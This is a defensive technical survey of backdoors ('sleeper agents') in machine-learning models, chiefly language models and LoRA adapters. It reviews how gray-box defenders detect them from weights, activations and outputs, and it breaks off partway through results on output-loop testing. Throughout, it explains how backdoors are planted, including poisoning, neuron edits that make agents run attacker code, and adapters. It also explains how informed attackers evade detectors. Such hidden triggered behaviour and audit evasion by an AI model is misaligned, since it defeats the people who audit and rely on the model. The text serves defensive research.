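# Defending against model backdoors with partial access: combining internal inspection and output testing

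## Model backdoors and what a gray-box defender can see

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model, either during training or by editing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes). The behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A trigger may be a phrase in a prompt, a patch of pixels in a photograph or a tone in a recording. In a model that processes graphs, such as social networks or molecules, it may be a small subgraph. The target behaviour is whatever the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present, such as accepting a stranger's voice as the account holder's. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, which is why researchers also use the terms "trojan" and "sleeper agent".

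The first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets, in 2017, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. The inventors of BadNets put a small patch on some training images and relabeled those images as a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later attackers extended the method to text, audio, malware detection and graphs.

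Few organisations that use a model have seen every step of how it was made. They rent training from a cloud company, download a finished model from a public repository or gather data from the internet. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of attacks on graph networks, points out that each of these practices reduces the owner's control over training. A buyer may have the weights but no record of the training data, while a customer of a hosted model may see only text and a few probabilities. The practical question is how much such defenders can still find out.

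### A policy with a hidden condition

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model produces output y when it receives input x. A backdoored model has two such distributions and switches between them:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) when x carries no trigger  
π(y | x) = π₁(y | x) when x carries the trigger

Here π₀ is close to what a clean model would do, and π₁ puts most of its probability on the target behaviour. For classifiers this reduces to two equations, which Yang and colleagues write as f(x + Δ) = y_t and f(x) = y. The model f returns the attacker's label y_t when the trigger Δ is added to the input x, and the correct label y when it is not. The distributions are more useful for language models, where no single right answer exists and the target may be a whole class of outputs, such as insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly describes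 a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do something malicious whenever the trigger phrase appears.

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high, as Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence.

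Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the trigger rarely appears by chance. Suppose a clean image classifier is right 95% of the time. A backdoored copy is also right on 95% of ordinary images but wrong on every triggered one, and the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary image in a million. If a tester draws 10,000 images at random, the probability that any of them carries the trigger is about 1%. A triggered image would add at most one error to the 500 or so that either model makes, and random sampling alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 22. The tester therefore cannot tell the two models apart, while the attacker, who supplies the trigger on purpose, succeeds every time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered image, the tester would need about three million random images, and would still have to notice that the resulting error was different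 from the ordinary ones.

Attackers have good reason to keep the trigger rare. Vassilev and colleagues include rarity in their definition of a trojan because a common trigger would harm the model's normal performance and raise suspicion. An accuracy test is therefore unlikely to reveal a trojan, since a competent attacker takes care to preserve the model's accuracy.

### How a backdoor gets in

Poisoning the training data is the best-studied way to insert a backdoor. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the attacker selects a fraction γ of the training set, adds the trigger to each selected example and changes its label to the target. With 50,000 images and γ = 1%, that means 500 altered images. The victim then trains in the usual way, with code the attacker need not have touched, adjusting the weights to reduce the error over the whole mixture. Training therefore rewards correct answers on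 the 49,500 clean images and the attacker's label on the 500 altered ones, and a large network has enough spare capacity to learn both.

Attackers vary this method in ways that affect detection. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so a search for mislabelled items misses them. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker. A static trigger is the same on every input, while a dynamic one changes from input to input, which defeats tests that look for one fixed pattern. Attackers have many opportunities to poison language models because developers collect text from a huge range of sources. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Attackers can also poison the later stages of training, in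 which developers use people's example answers and preference ratings.

A second way to plant a backdoor is to publish a poisoned checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, for others to download. The attacker trains the model and so has full control of the data and the objective. An attacker can also put a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small file that customises a published base model. For a weight matrix W, the adapter stores two thin matrices B and A, and the customised model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; an adapter of rank 16 changes it with about 131,000. People share adapters freely because the files are small. Further training by the recipient may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

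An attacker with write access to the stored weights can edit them directly, without any training. In November 2026 Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that changes to fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent, a model that acts through software tools, into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the researchers altered rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date could make the agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task, with the permissions it already had. Two days later Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can also lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. These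 attacks are demonstrations, and Microsoft had not observed anyone using the neuron-editing technique in the wild. As Vassilev and colleagues describe them, the real poisoning incidents they list (a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service) do not involve a secret trigger.

The last main route is a malicious update. In federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send only weight changes to a central server, one dishonest participant can send a change that contains a backdoor. Attackers can also tamper with the training code or the network's architecture.

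These routes can all lead to the same behaviour, but they leave different evidence. Data poisoning leaves altered examples in the dataset, which may no longer be available. An edit to ten neurons leaves no trace in the data but makes a large change in a few places in the weights. A defender's chances of finding the backdoor therefore depend on whether they can inspect the part of the system where the attack left evidence.

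### Three meanings of "gray-box"

Security researchers describe a defender's access to a model on a scale from white-box to black-box. A white-box defender can see the model's architecture, weights, training data and training process, though Abad and colleagues add that this defender does not know whether the data is poisoned. A black-box defender can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Authors broadly agree on these two definitions but disagree about the levels of access between them.

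Yang and colleagues call a defence gray-box when the defender has partial insight into the model, such as limited information about the architecture or partial access to the training or update process. They say such a defender can combine internal checks on the accessible components with analysis of the model's external behaviour. Abad and colleagues call a defence gray-box if it is neither white-box nor black-box, and give the example of a defender who has the weights but not the training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who present a detector for backdoors in speech models in *STEP*, limit the term to cases like that example. They define a gray-box defence as one with access to the model's internals, such as its parameters or intermediate values, but not to the original training data.

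The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, was still current in November 2026. It defines gray-box for attackers but has no matching scale for defenders. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture without the parameters, or the whole model without the training data, or might have data from the same distribution as the training set. The attacker's definition can't simply be applied to defenders. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has access to the training data but not the model, whereas a gray-box defender sees the model but not the training data.

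The disagreement matters in practice because it affects which methods are compared with each other. Under Abad and colleagues' definition, an auditor who has the training data but not the resulting model is a gray-box defender. The definition in *STEP* excludes this auditor because it requires access to the model's internals. Authors also apply their own definitions inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list trigger inversion, which reconstructs a likely trigger from a model's parameters, among the white-box methods that need both data and internals. But Vassilev and colleagues describe the first trigger inversion method as working from test samples. Yang and colleagues count strict data cleaning as a black-box measure, although it requires access to the data.

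From here on, a "gray-box" defender is one who sees more than inputs and outputs, but less than the whole model, its training data and its training process. Abad and colleagues use the term similarly. The narrower definition in *STEP* is tidier, but it would exclude real defenders, such as an auditor who has only the data. Because our definition is broad, any claim about a gray-box method needs a statement of exactly what the defender has access to.

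Access to token probabilities is a borderline case. Some hosted language models return the probabilities of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) along with the text. Wang and colleagues would call this black-box access, and Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a richer form of query access. It counts as gray-box here because the probabilities reveal part of the computation that the text doesn't reveal. If a model gives a 2% chance to the first word of an attacker's command, a single answer will rarely include that word, but a defender can see it immediately in the probabilities.

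### Five common positions

The table shows what a defender can learn from each position. An internal check uses weights, activations (the intermediate values a network produces while processing an input), attention patterns (how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token) or updates. An output test uses only what the model returns for the defender's inputs.

| What the defender holds | Typical case | What the defender can compute | What the defender cannot compute |
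|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, without the training data | A company downloads an open model | Statistics of the weights; activations, attention patterns and gradients on any chosen input; all output tests; an optimised search for triggers | Which training examples were poisoned; how the weights differ from a clean original, unless a reference model exists |
| A LoRA adapter and its base model | A team installs a customisation file from a public repository | Everything in the row above; the exact weight change BA; the difference in behaviour with and without the adapter | The examples behind the adapter; from the comparison alone, whether the base model has a backdoor of its own |
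| A service that returns token probabilities | A business pays for a hosted model | Probabilities for chosen prompts, and how they shift when the prompt changes | Weights, activations and gradients; the full distribution, if the service reveals only the top few tokens |
| Training data, without the resulting model | A data supplier or auditor checks a dataset | Odd or repeated patterns; suspicious labels; the activations of a substitute model that the auditor trains on the same data | Whether the real model learned the backdoor; anything that entered through edited weights or training code |
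| Updates, without the data behind them | A server combines weight changes from many participants | The size and direction of each update; its distance from the others; the behaviour of the combined model | The examples that produced an update; with certainty, whether an unusual update reflects poison or merely unusual honest data |

A reference model is a model that the defender believes to be clean and compares with the suspect one. Having one can help more than any additional access to the suspect model. Pogorelec reports Microsoft's advice that advanced agents can spot anomalous neuron edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. A defender who has all the suspect model's weights but no trustworthy original can still analyze them extensively, but may not be able to interpret the results.

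These positions can be only partly ranked by what the defender can see. Whoever holds the weights can compute everything that a customer of the hosted service can, at least for the same model. But the holder of the data and the holder of the weights each see things that the other cannot, and neither is clearly better off. If the attacker edited the stored weights, the data auditor will find nothing wrong because the dataset is clean. If a few hundred poisoned sentences caused the backdoor, the auditor has those sentences somewhere in the dataset, while the holder of the weights has only their diffuse effect on billions of parameters.

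The table leaves out trusted clean examples that played no part in training, because nearly everyone assumes the defender has some. Abad and colleagues assume this at every level of access and call it standard in the literature. A defense that works "without the training data" therefore usually still needs some data. Clean examples are easy to find for a common task such as recognising everyday objects, but harder to find for a specialised medical or industrial model. A method that needs several thousand of them may be impractical for the buyers with most reason to worry.

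### Is the model poisoned, or is this input triggered?

Defenders may need to detect backdoored models or triggered inputs, and a detector that is good for one task may be useless for the other. A model-level detector, D(f), checks whether a model f contains a backdoor and returns yes or no. An input-level detector checks whether a particular input carries a trigger. Wang and colleagues write it as D(x, f), where x is the input, and it returns 1 for a triggered input and 0 otherwise.

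The model-level question usually comes up once, before deployment, and the defender can spend hours on it, but must find evidence of a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. An input-level detector runs while the model is in use, often under a tight time limit, but it can examine the trigger itself, because an attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor. It cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has yet tried to activate. It should also not flag inputs to a clean model, since an odd phrase is harmless if it triggers no hidden behaviour.

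Defenders who see the training pipeline ask the same yes-or-no question about individual training examples or updates. In every case the detector either flags an item (a model, an input, an example or an update) or lets it pass, so the same few measures apply.

Recall is the share of poisoned items that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Suppose a company screens 200 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned, with a test that has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 9 of the 10 poisoned adapters and about 2 of the 190 clean ones, so most of the flagged adapters are poisoned and a person can check all 11 or so.

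If an input-level test with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate screens a million requests, ten of which carry a trigger, it catches nine and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in 1,100 is real. A false positive rate that is excellent for screening models can therefore be far too high for screening traffic. Readers can conclude little from published rates unless they know how rare the poisoned items are and what happens to flagged items.

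Most tests produce a score, and the defender chooses a threshold above which to flag an item. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two poisoned items score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned item scores higher in five of the six poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

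AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but it can greatly overstate how well a detector works in practice. Suppose that out of 1,000 clean inputs, ten score above every poisoned input and the other 990 score below every poisoned input. The AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a poisoned input also flags those ten clean ones, so recall is zero at any false positive rate below 1%. For the service with a million requests, a threshold low enough to catch any attack would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

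## Inspecting weights without the training data

If a defender has a fine-tuned model's weights and can find its base model, the check that takes the least compute is to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, ΔW = W_suspect − W_base, for each weight matrix. A LoRA adapter already contains this change as ΔW = BA, so the defender can skip the subtraction. The defender doesn't have to run the suspect model in either case, which is an advantage if running it might do damage.

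ΔW contains every change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, useful or malicious. A backdoor is hard to recognise among these millions of small numbers, most of which reflect the model's legitimate task.

### Singular values of the weight change

Most methods begin by splitting ΔW into simpler pieces. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The pieces are numbered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. When the incoming vector matches v₁, the fine-tuned matrix adds σ₁ times u₁ to the base matrix's output.

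Suppose ΔW has the rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6). The input (1, 0) produces (3, 4), which has length 5, and the input (0, 1) produces (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The two outputs are perpendicular, so the singular values are 5 and 1, and the strongest output direction is (0.6, 0.8). The overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √26, or about 5.1. Another change with two singular values of 3.6 would have about the same overall size but no dominant direction.

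Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that the strongest output directions correspond to behaviours the model learned during fine-tuning. They examined a model that other researchers had poisoned to obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared. One direction from layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a defender who kept just the top few would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 per matrix, mainly to monitor inputs while the model is in use.

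### A detector for LoRA adapters

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) uses singular values to test for backdoors automatically. The researchers hypothesize that a backdoor should concentrate the weight change in a few strong directions because it is a simple rule linking one phrase to one response. Ordinary training data should spread the change more evenly.

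The test covers one layer, the 21st, and the four matrices of its attention mechanism. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values per matrix, and the researchers compute them from a 16 × 16 matrix instead of the full-sized product. They then calculate five statistics. Four of them depend only on the singular values, and the two small examples above show how they behave:

| Statistic | Singular values 5 and 1 | Singular values 3.6 and 3.6 |
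|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, σ₁ | 5 | 3.6 |
| Overall size | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Share of the total in σ₁ | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the shares (higher means more even) | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest. Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter.

To learn which values are suspicious, the researchers needed adapters they already knew to be clean or poisoned. For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), they assembled 400 clean adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets covering tasks such as coding, arithmetic and question answering. They added 100 poisoned adapters, half triggered by the rare token "cf" and half by the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data for these adapters.

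The researchers used 80% of these 500 adapters to put the 20 statistics on a common scale and fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the statistics into a score between 0 and 1. They used the other 20% to set the threshold. If the highest clean score b is below the lowest poisoned score p, the threshold is b + (p − b)/4. For example, it would be 0.35 with b = 0.2 and p = 0.8. If the scores overlap, the threshold is the value that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate.

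The detector made no mistakes on a fresh set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for any of the three base models. This is a strong result, but with only 50 clean adapters tested, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 clean adapters. The test adapters also came from the same sources as the calibration set and had the same two kinds of trigger. The experiment therefore shows that the detector recognises new examples of attacks it has been calibrated on, but provides much weaker evidence about how it handles other attacks.

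The fingerprint seems to vary between setups. The overall size of the change, used alone, barely separated clean from poisoned adapters, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61, while kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation from simple size statistics on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that adapters for the same base model resemble each other more than poisoned adapters for different base models do, so a defender has to build a new calibration set for every model family, which includes training about 100 backdoored adapters. A large repository could do this for its most popular models, but a company that wants to check one download probably could not.

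Two other limits are more serious. The researchers assumed an attacker who does not know about the test, and they acknowledge that one who knew about it might spread the malicious change over more directions. It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

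### From directions to words

Translating the directions in ΔW into words can help a defender learn what the backdoor does, which a score does not show. A language model carries a running vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A defender can apply that matrix to an output direction u to see which words u promotes.

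Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds, so the researchers first multiplied each direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those later layers. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, a whale-related word ranked first out of 72,558. The high share of poisoned examples, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, made these backdoors easier to find. In a large legitimate fine-tune with a few hundred poisoned examples, the strongest directions might reflect only the legitimate part.

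Khilar looks for the trigger instead, reasoning that if fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular token, it must have changed the matrices that receive that token's vector in a way that affects that vector more than others. The method first runs the trusted base model to obtain a typical vector x for every token at every inspected layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the vectors can be reused for all later suspect models. The method then computes the length of ΔW·x for each token, where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to a matrix.

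These raw lengths are almost useless, because any fine-tune of a given base model amplifies much the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in a small set of clean fine-tunes of the same base. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models. But when Khilar acted as an attacker and added a penalty on the same statistic to the training objective, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. All these models had fewer than half a billion parameters.

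### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, introduced in September 2026, costs far more but does not require known poisoned models or even the exact base model. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean, the anchor, and trains it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt x and layer l, with activations h taken at the last token of the prompt, training minimises the sum of

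‖h_l(reference, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖²

The suspect model's weights stay fixed while the copy is trained on ordinary prompts. These almost never contain the trigger, so the copy, now the reference model, learns the suspect's normal behaviour without being trained on the hidden one. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for prompts where they still differ. One score sums the distances between the two models' activations across layers. The other sums 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the activations, which ignores their length, and it usually separated the prompts better.

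To reduce noise in the scores, the researchers averaged them over groups of ten related prompts. A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote 518 groups covering ordinary requests, although the researchers asked it for a few groups on topics close to a trigger. For each group, the defender computes z, the number of standard deviations by which the group's average score is above the average for ordinary prompts.

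The main example is a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses an obsession with the series. A typical group of prompts had an average cosine score of 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The Harry Potter group scored about 0.004 (z ≈ 5.9), even though its prompts mentioned the books without expressing an obsession and so did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who read the list from the highest score down would get a strong hint about the trigger without having to guess it first.

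If 518 scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will typically have a z of about 3 by chance. A value of 5.9 is far above that, but some of the other successes are not. One backdoor activated only when a user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy opinion. Its relevant groups had z-values between 2.8 and 3.1, and an auditor could easily see values that high at the top of a list for a clean model.

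The same caution applies to the finding that a backdoor can be detected before it is stable. As Haselhorst and colleagues installed a backdoor step by step, the z-value of the related group passed 1.645 within a few dozen training steps, while the model was still misfiring on many prompts without the trigger. But 1.645 marks only the top 5%, and the researchers knew which group to watch. An auditor who didn't know would have had about 26 of the 518 groups as candidates at that stage.

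They also tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker trained the suspect with a penalty for any difference between its activations and the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. In the hardest version for the defender, the penalty applied both to ordinary prompts and to prompts that nearly matched the trigger. Without a penalty, the backdoor fired on every triggered prompt and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the mildest penalty, the backdoor fired on 48% of triggered prompts and the group fell to 31st, with a z of 1.64. With the strongest, it fired on 13% and the group fell to 86th.

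The researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor seems too optimistic. A backdoor that works 48% of the time is still useful to someone who can rephrase the request and try again. If attempts succeed independently, four of them give a 93% chance of at least one success. Few auditors would look closely at the 31st group on a list. The test does show that evading detection makes the backdoor less reliable, and there is no comparable evidence for Khilar's method. But the test covered only one backdoor, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

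The defender needs a clean anchor, two sets of prompts and the suspect model's activations at many layers, which in practice requires having its weights. Each audit takes roughly as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run on 10,000 examples. The suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models need more compute. The method therefore suits a company considering one important model better than a repository screening thousands. It also works poorly for triggers that have no meaning. For two models that obeyed harmful requests after an arbitrary memorised string, the top groups showed that someone had tampered with refusals but did not help identify the string.

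### When the base model is unknown or the adapter is merged

Anyone can merge an adapter into a model by storing W + BA as a single matrix, then publish the result as an ordinary model. A defender who has the original W can subtract it to recover BA. This does not recover B and A separately, but the 20 statistics above depend only on their product. Rounding makes the recovered BA less accurate, and in some 16-bit formats the rounding errors can be about as large as BA itself. However, the errors are spread over thousands of directions, while a rank-16 adapter changes the weights in only 16, so the strongest of those should remain visible. Compression to four bits introduces much larger errors and could hide them.

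If the publisher merged several adapters or trained the model further, subtraction gives only the combined change. A detector calibrated on single adapters may then be unreliable, because a large harmless change can hide a small malicious one.

Without the base model, the defender has much less information. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size, so the singular values of W itself mostly reflect the original training. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed W directly, and their detection results ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. A defender has no obvious way to know in advance which kind of model they have.

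Identifying the base model is therefore worth some effort, and the small size of the change also makes this easier. If a defender subtracts each candidate base model of the same shape from the suspect model, the correct one should leave a difference of a fraction of a percent, and an unrelated one should leave a difference as large as the weights themselves.

A defender may need more than the right base model to find a trigger. For one trigger, "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared three backdoored models with progressively worse references. When the reference was a clean twin trained on the same prompts, and scores were standardised against other clean models, "protocol" ranked first in all three. With only the base model as a reference and no standardisation, it ranked first, third and fifth. The same base-model comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model ranked "protocol" between 370th and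 666th. Ideally, the defender would have the base model and several clean fine-tunes of it, which is realistic for popular open models but unlikely for obscure ones.

An attacker can also make subtracting the correct base model useless by reordering the hidden units inside a layer along with their connections, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. When Petrowitsch and colleagues did this to the whale backdoor, with some rescaling, the difference from the base became noise, and the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st place to 101st. In principle, a defender can undo the reordering by matching each hidden unit to the most similar one in the base model, because fine-tuning changes each unit so little.

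Activation-matched fine-tuning is less sensitive to the choice of reference model (the anchor), because training removes many of the ordinary differences between the two models. It worked with an anchor that shared the suspect's base model but was not its direct ancestor. The signal was much weaker with an anchor from another model family. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor to audit two backdoored Qwen models, the z-values of the actual trigger prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4. For one of the Qwen models, the ten groups with the highest cosine scores contained nothing relevant to the backdoor.

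### When only some layers are visible

A supplier might reveal a few layers for inspection and keep the rest secret. Little research addresses this case directly, but several experiments involved reading only part of a model, and their results give some idea of what the defender would lose without access to the rest.

Khilar's method, the most informative example, inspects five of the first nine layers of a 32-layer model, which is enough to detect ordinary backdoors. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged during training, the signal moved to later layers among the first nine, and the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases. When the attacker excluded the first 13 layers from training and gave them harmless-looking weight changes instead, the method failed in all 16 cases. In half of these models the harmless-looking changes were random noise, and the backdoors still worked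 every time. A defender who inspects a fixed, publicly known set of layers can therefore expect an informed attacker to use the others.

Choosing which layers to inspect after looking at the suspect model is no safer. Khilar tried starting from the earliest layers that showed any change. The attacker responded by retraining the untouched layers on clean data, so the inspection started in the wrong place and the method failed in all ten cases.

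Inspecting more layers did not always help. In one of the models where the method failed, a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed the trigger, while a scan of only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked it first. The method takes each token's highest score at any layer, and some layers produce high scores even in clean models, so their scores hid those from the informative layers.

Studies also disagree on which layers to request. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored the separation between clean and poisoned adapters from 0 to 1, and found 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Khilar found early layers sufficient, and attributes the discrepancy to the use of adapters in one study and full fine-tuning in the other. But the adapter experiment measured separation at the layer that had been fine-tuned, so it does not show what a defender would see at layer 21 if the attacker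 had changed only layer 5.

Detection also depends on which matrices within a layer are decoded. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode only the matrices that add to the residual stream. When they trained the whale backdoor by changing only the matrices that take the residual stream as input, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 261st under their best weight-based method.

Partial inspection is therefore useful for finding a backdoor but poor at ruling one out, and it is a weak basis for repair. Khilar restored every inspected weight in a backdoored model to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The trace in the inspected layers was a by-product of the training that installed the backdoor, and the target behaviour did not depend on it.

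### False alarms from harmless fine-tuning

Every method in this section measures what is unusual about a model, but legitimate fine-tuning can also make a model unusual. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined the official chat versions of three open models, they found directions for mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. None of these is a backdoor, but each is a specific behaviour that leaves the kind of distinct mark on the weights that defenders look for.

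Training settings can cause false alarms. Besides naming the trigger, Khilar's method can flag a model whose highest token score exceeds any seen in clean models. It flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Scaling every weight change to a standard size removed both false alarms and still caught all the backdoored models in that test. The original false positive rate was lower because all the clean models used to measure it shared one training recipe. Developers use different recipes, so a defender should calibrate on as varied a set of clean models as possible.

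Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a stricter check by training a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. For four of the five backdoors, words for the hidden behaviour ranked high only in the backdoored model. The exception was a backdoor that switched off refusals. In the adapter version, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked just as high in the control, because both models had learned something about refusing. A method for finding triggers had a similar problem. It ranked the trigger near the top for three of the backdoors, but also for their controls. A high rank shows that the model learned to recognise the phrase, but finding out what the phrase does requires running the model.

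These controls do not cover a model without a backdoor that someone trained to talk about whales. Its weights would probably promote the same words as the whale backdoor's, so the defender would have to find out whether the model under inspection talks about whales without a secret phrase or only after one.

Activation-matched fine-tuning can also produce false alarms. Two honestly trained chat models often handle dangerous requests differently, so an anchor that is not the suspect's ancestor will differ from it on those prompts even if nobody has tampered with either model. Haselhorst and colleagues also caution that one of their suspects, which had learned to cheat on coding tests, had been trained almost entirely on such tasks. Its high score on prompts about grading may reflect the subject of its training and not the cheating. All twelve models in their main comparison had a known or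 suspected hidden behaviour, so the results give no false positive rate for clean models. Some group of prompts will always score highest, and until someone audits a varied collection of clean models in the same way, a defender will find it hard to say how high the top score must be to justify rejecting a model.

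## Testing outputs without knowing the trigger

The main difficulty in testing a model's outputs is that the tester does not know which prompt will activate the backdoor.

### How large the search is

Suppose the trigger is a string of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2 does. The number of possible strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Trying every candidate string at a million prompts per second would take about a billion years. A tester who sent a million random strings would have about a 3 in 10¹⁷ chance of hitting the trigger.

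Defenders of image classifiers avoid this kind of search by adjusting pixels in small steps and tracking how the output changes. Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the large, discrete search space as one reason the image methods transfer poorly to language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the optimisation objective oscillates severely there, so the search often fails to converge.

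The figure of 3.4 × 10²² is too pessimistic because it assumes that only the exact trigger works. Partial or slightly altered triggers often activate a backdoor too, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*. If any two neighbouring tokens of the five were enough, four of the roughly one billion possible pairs would work, or one in 256 million. If any single token were enough, the tester could cover the whole vocabulary with 32,000 prompts, a practical number.

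Leaked training text can shrink the search much further. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and that a tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce them. A leaked passage of 100 tokens contains only 96 strings of five consecutive tokens. If the trigger is one of them, the tester can find it in minutes by trying each one.

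### When the service returns only text

A tester who sees only text can use the model's own output as new prompts. Hasan and Hossain tried this in August 2026, calling it "self-feeding" (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*). The tester sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends the reply back as the next prompt without the earlier conversation, and repeats. The idea is that the text will drift from jokes towards whatever the model saw during fine-tuning, which may include the trigger.

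Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each. In 1,600 of these, the answer to a request such as "show my login credentials" was the name of a type of attack. They then started 20 chains from 20 everyday prompts on each fine-tuned model, and did the same on the clean original models. Each chain ran for up to ten steps and stopped early if a keyword check found a malicious reply.

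| Model | Chains that found the backdoor (of 20) | False alarms on the clean original (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 |

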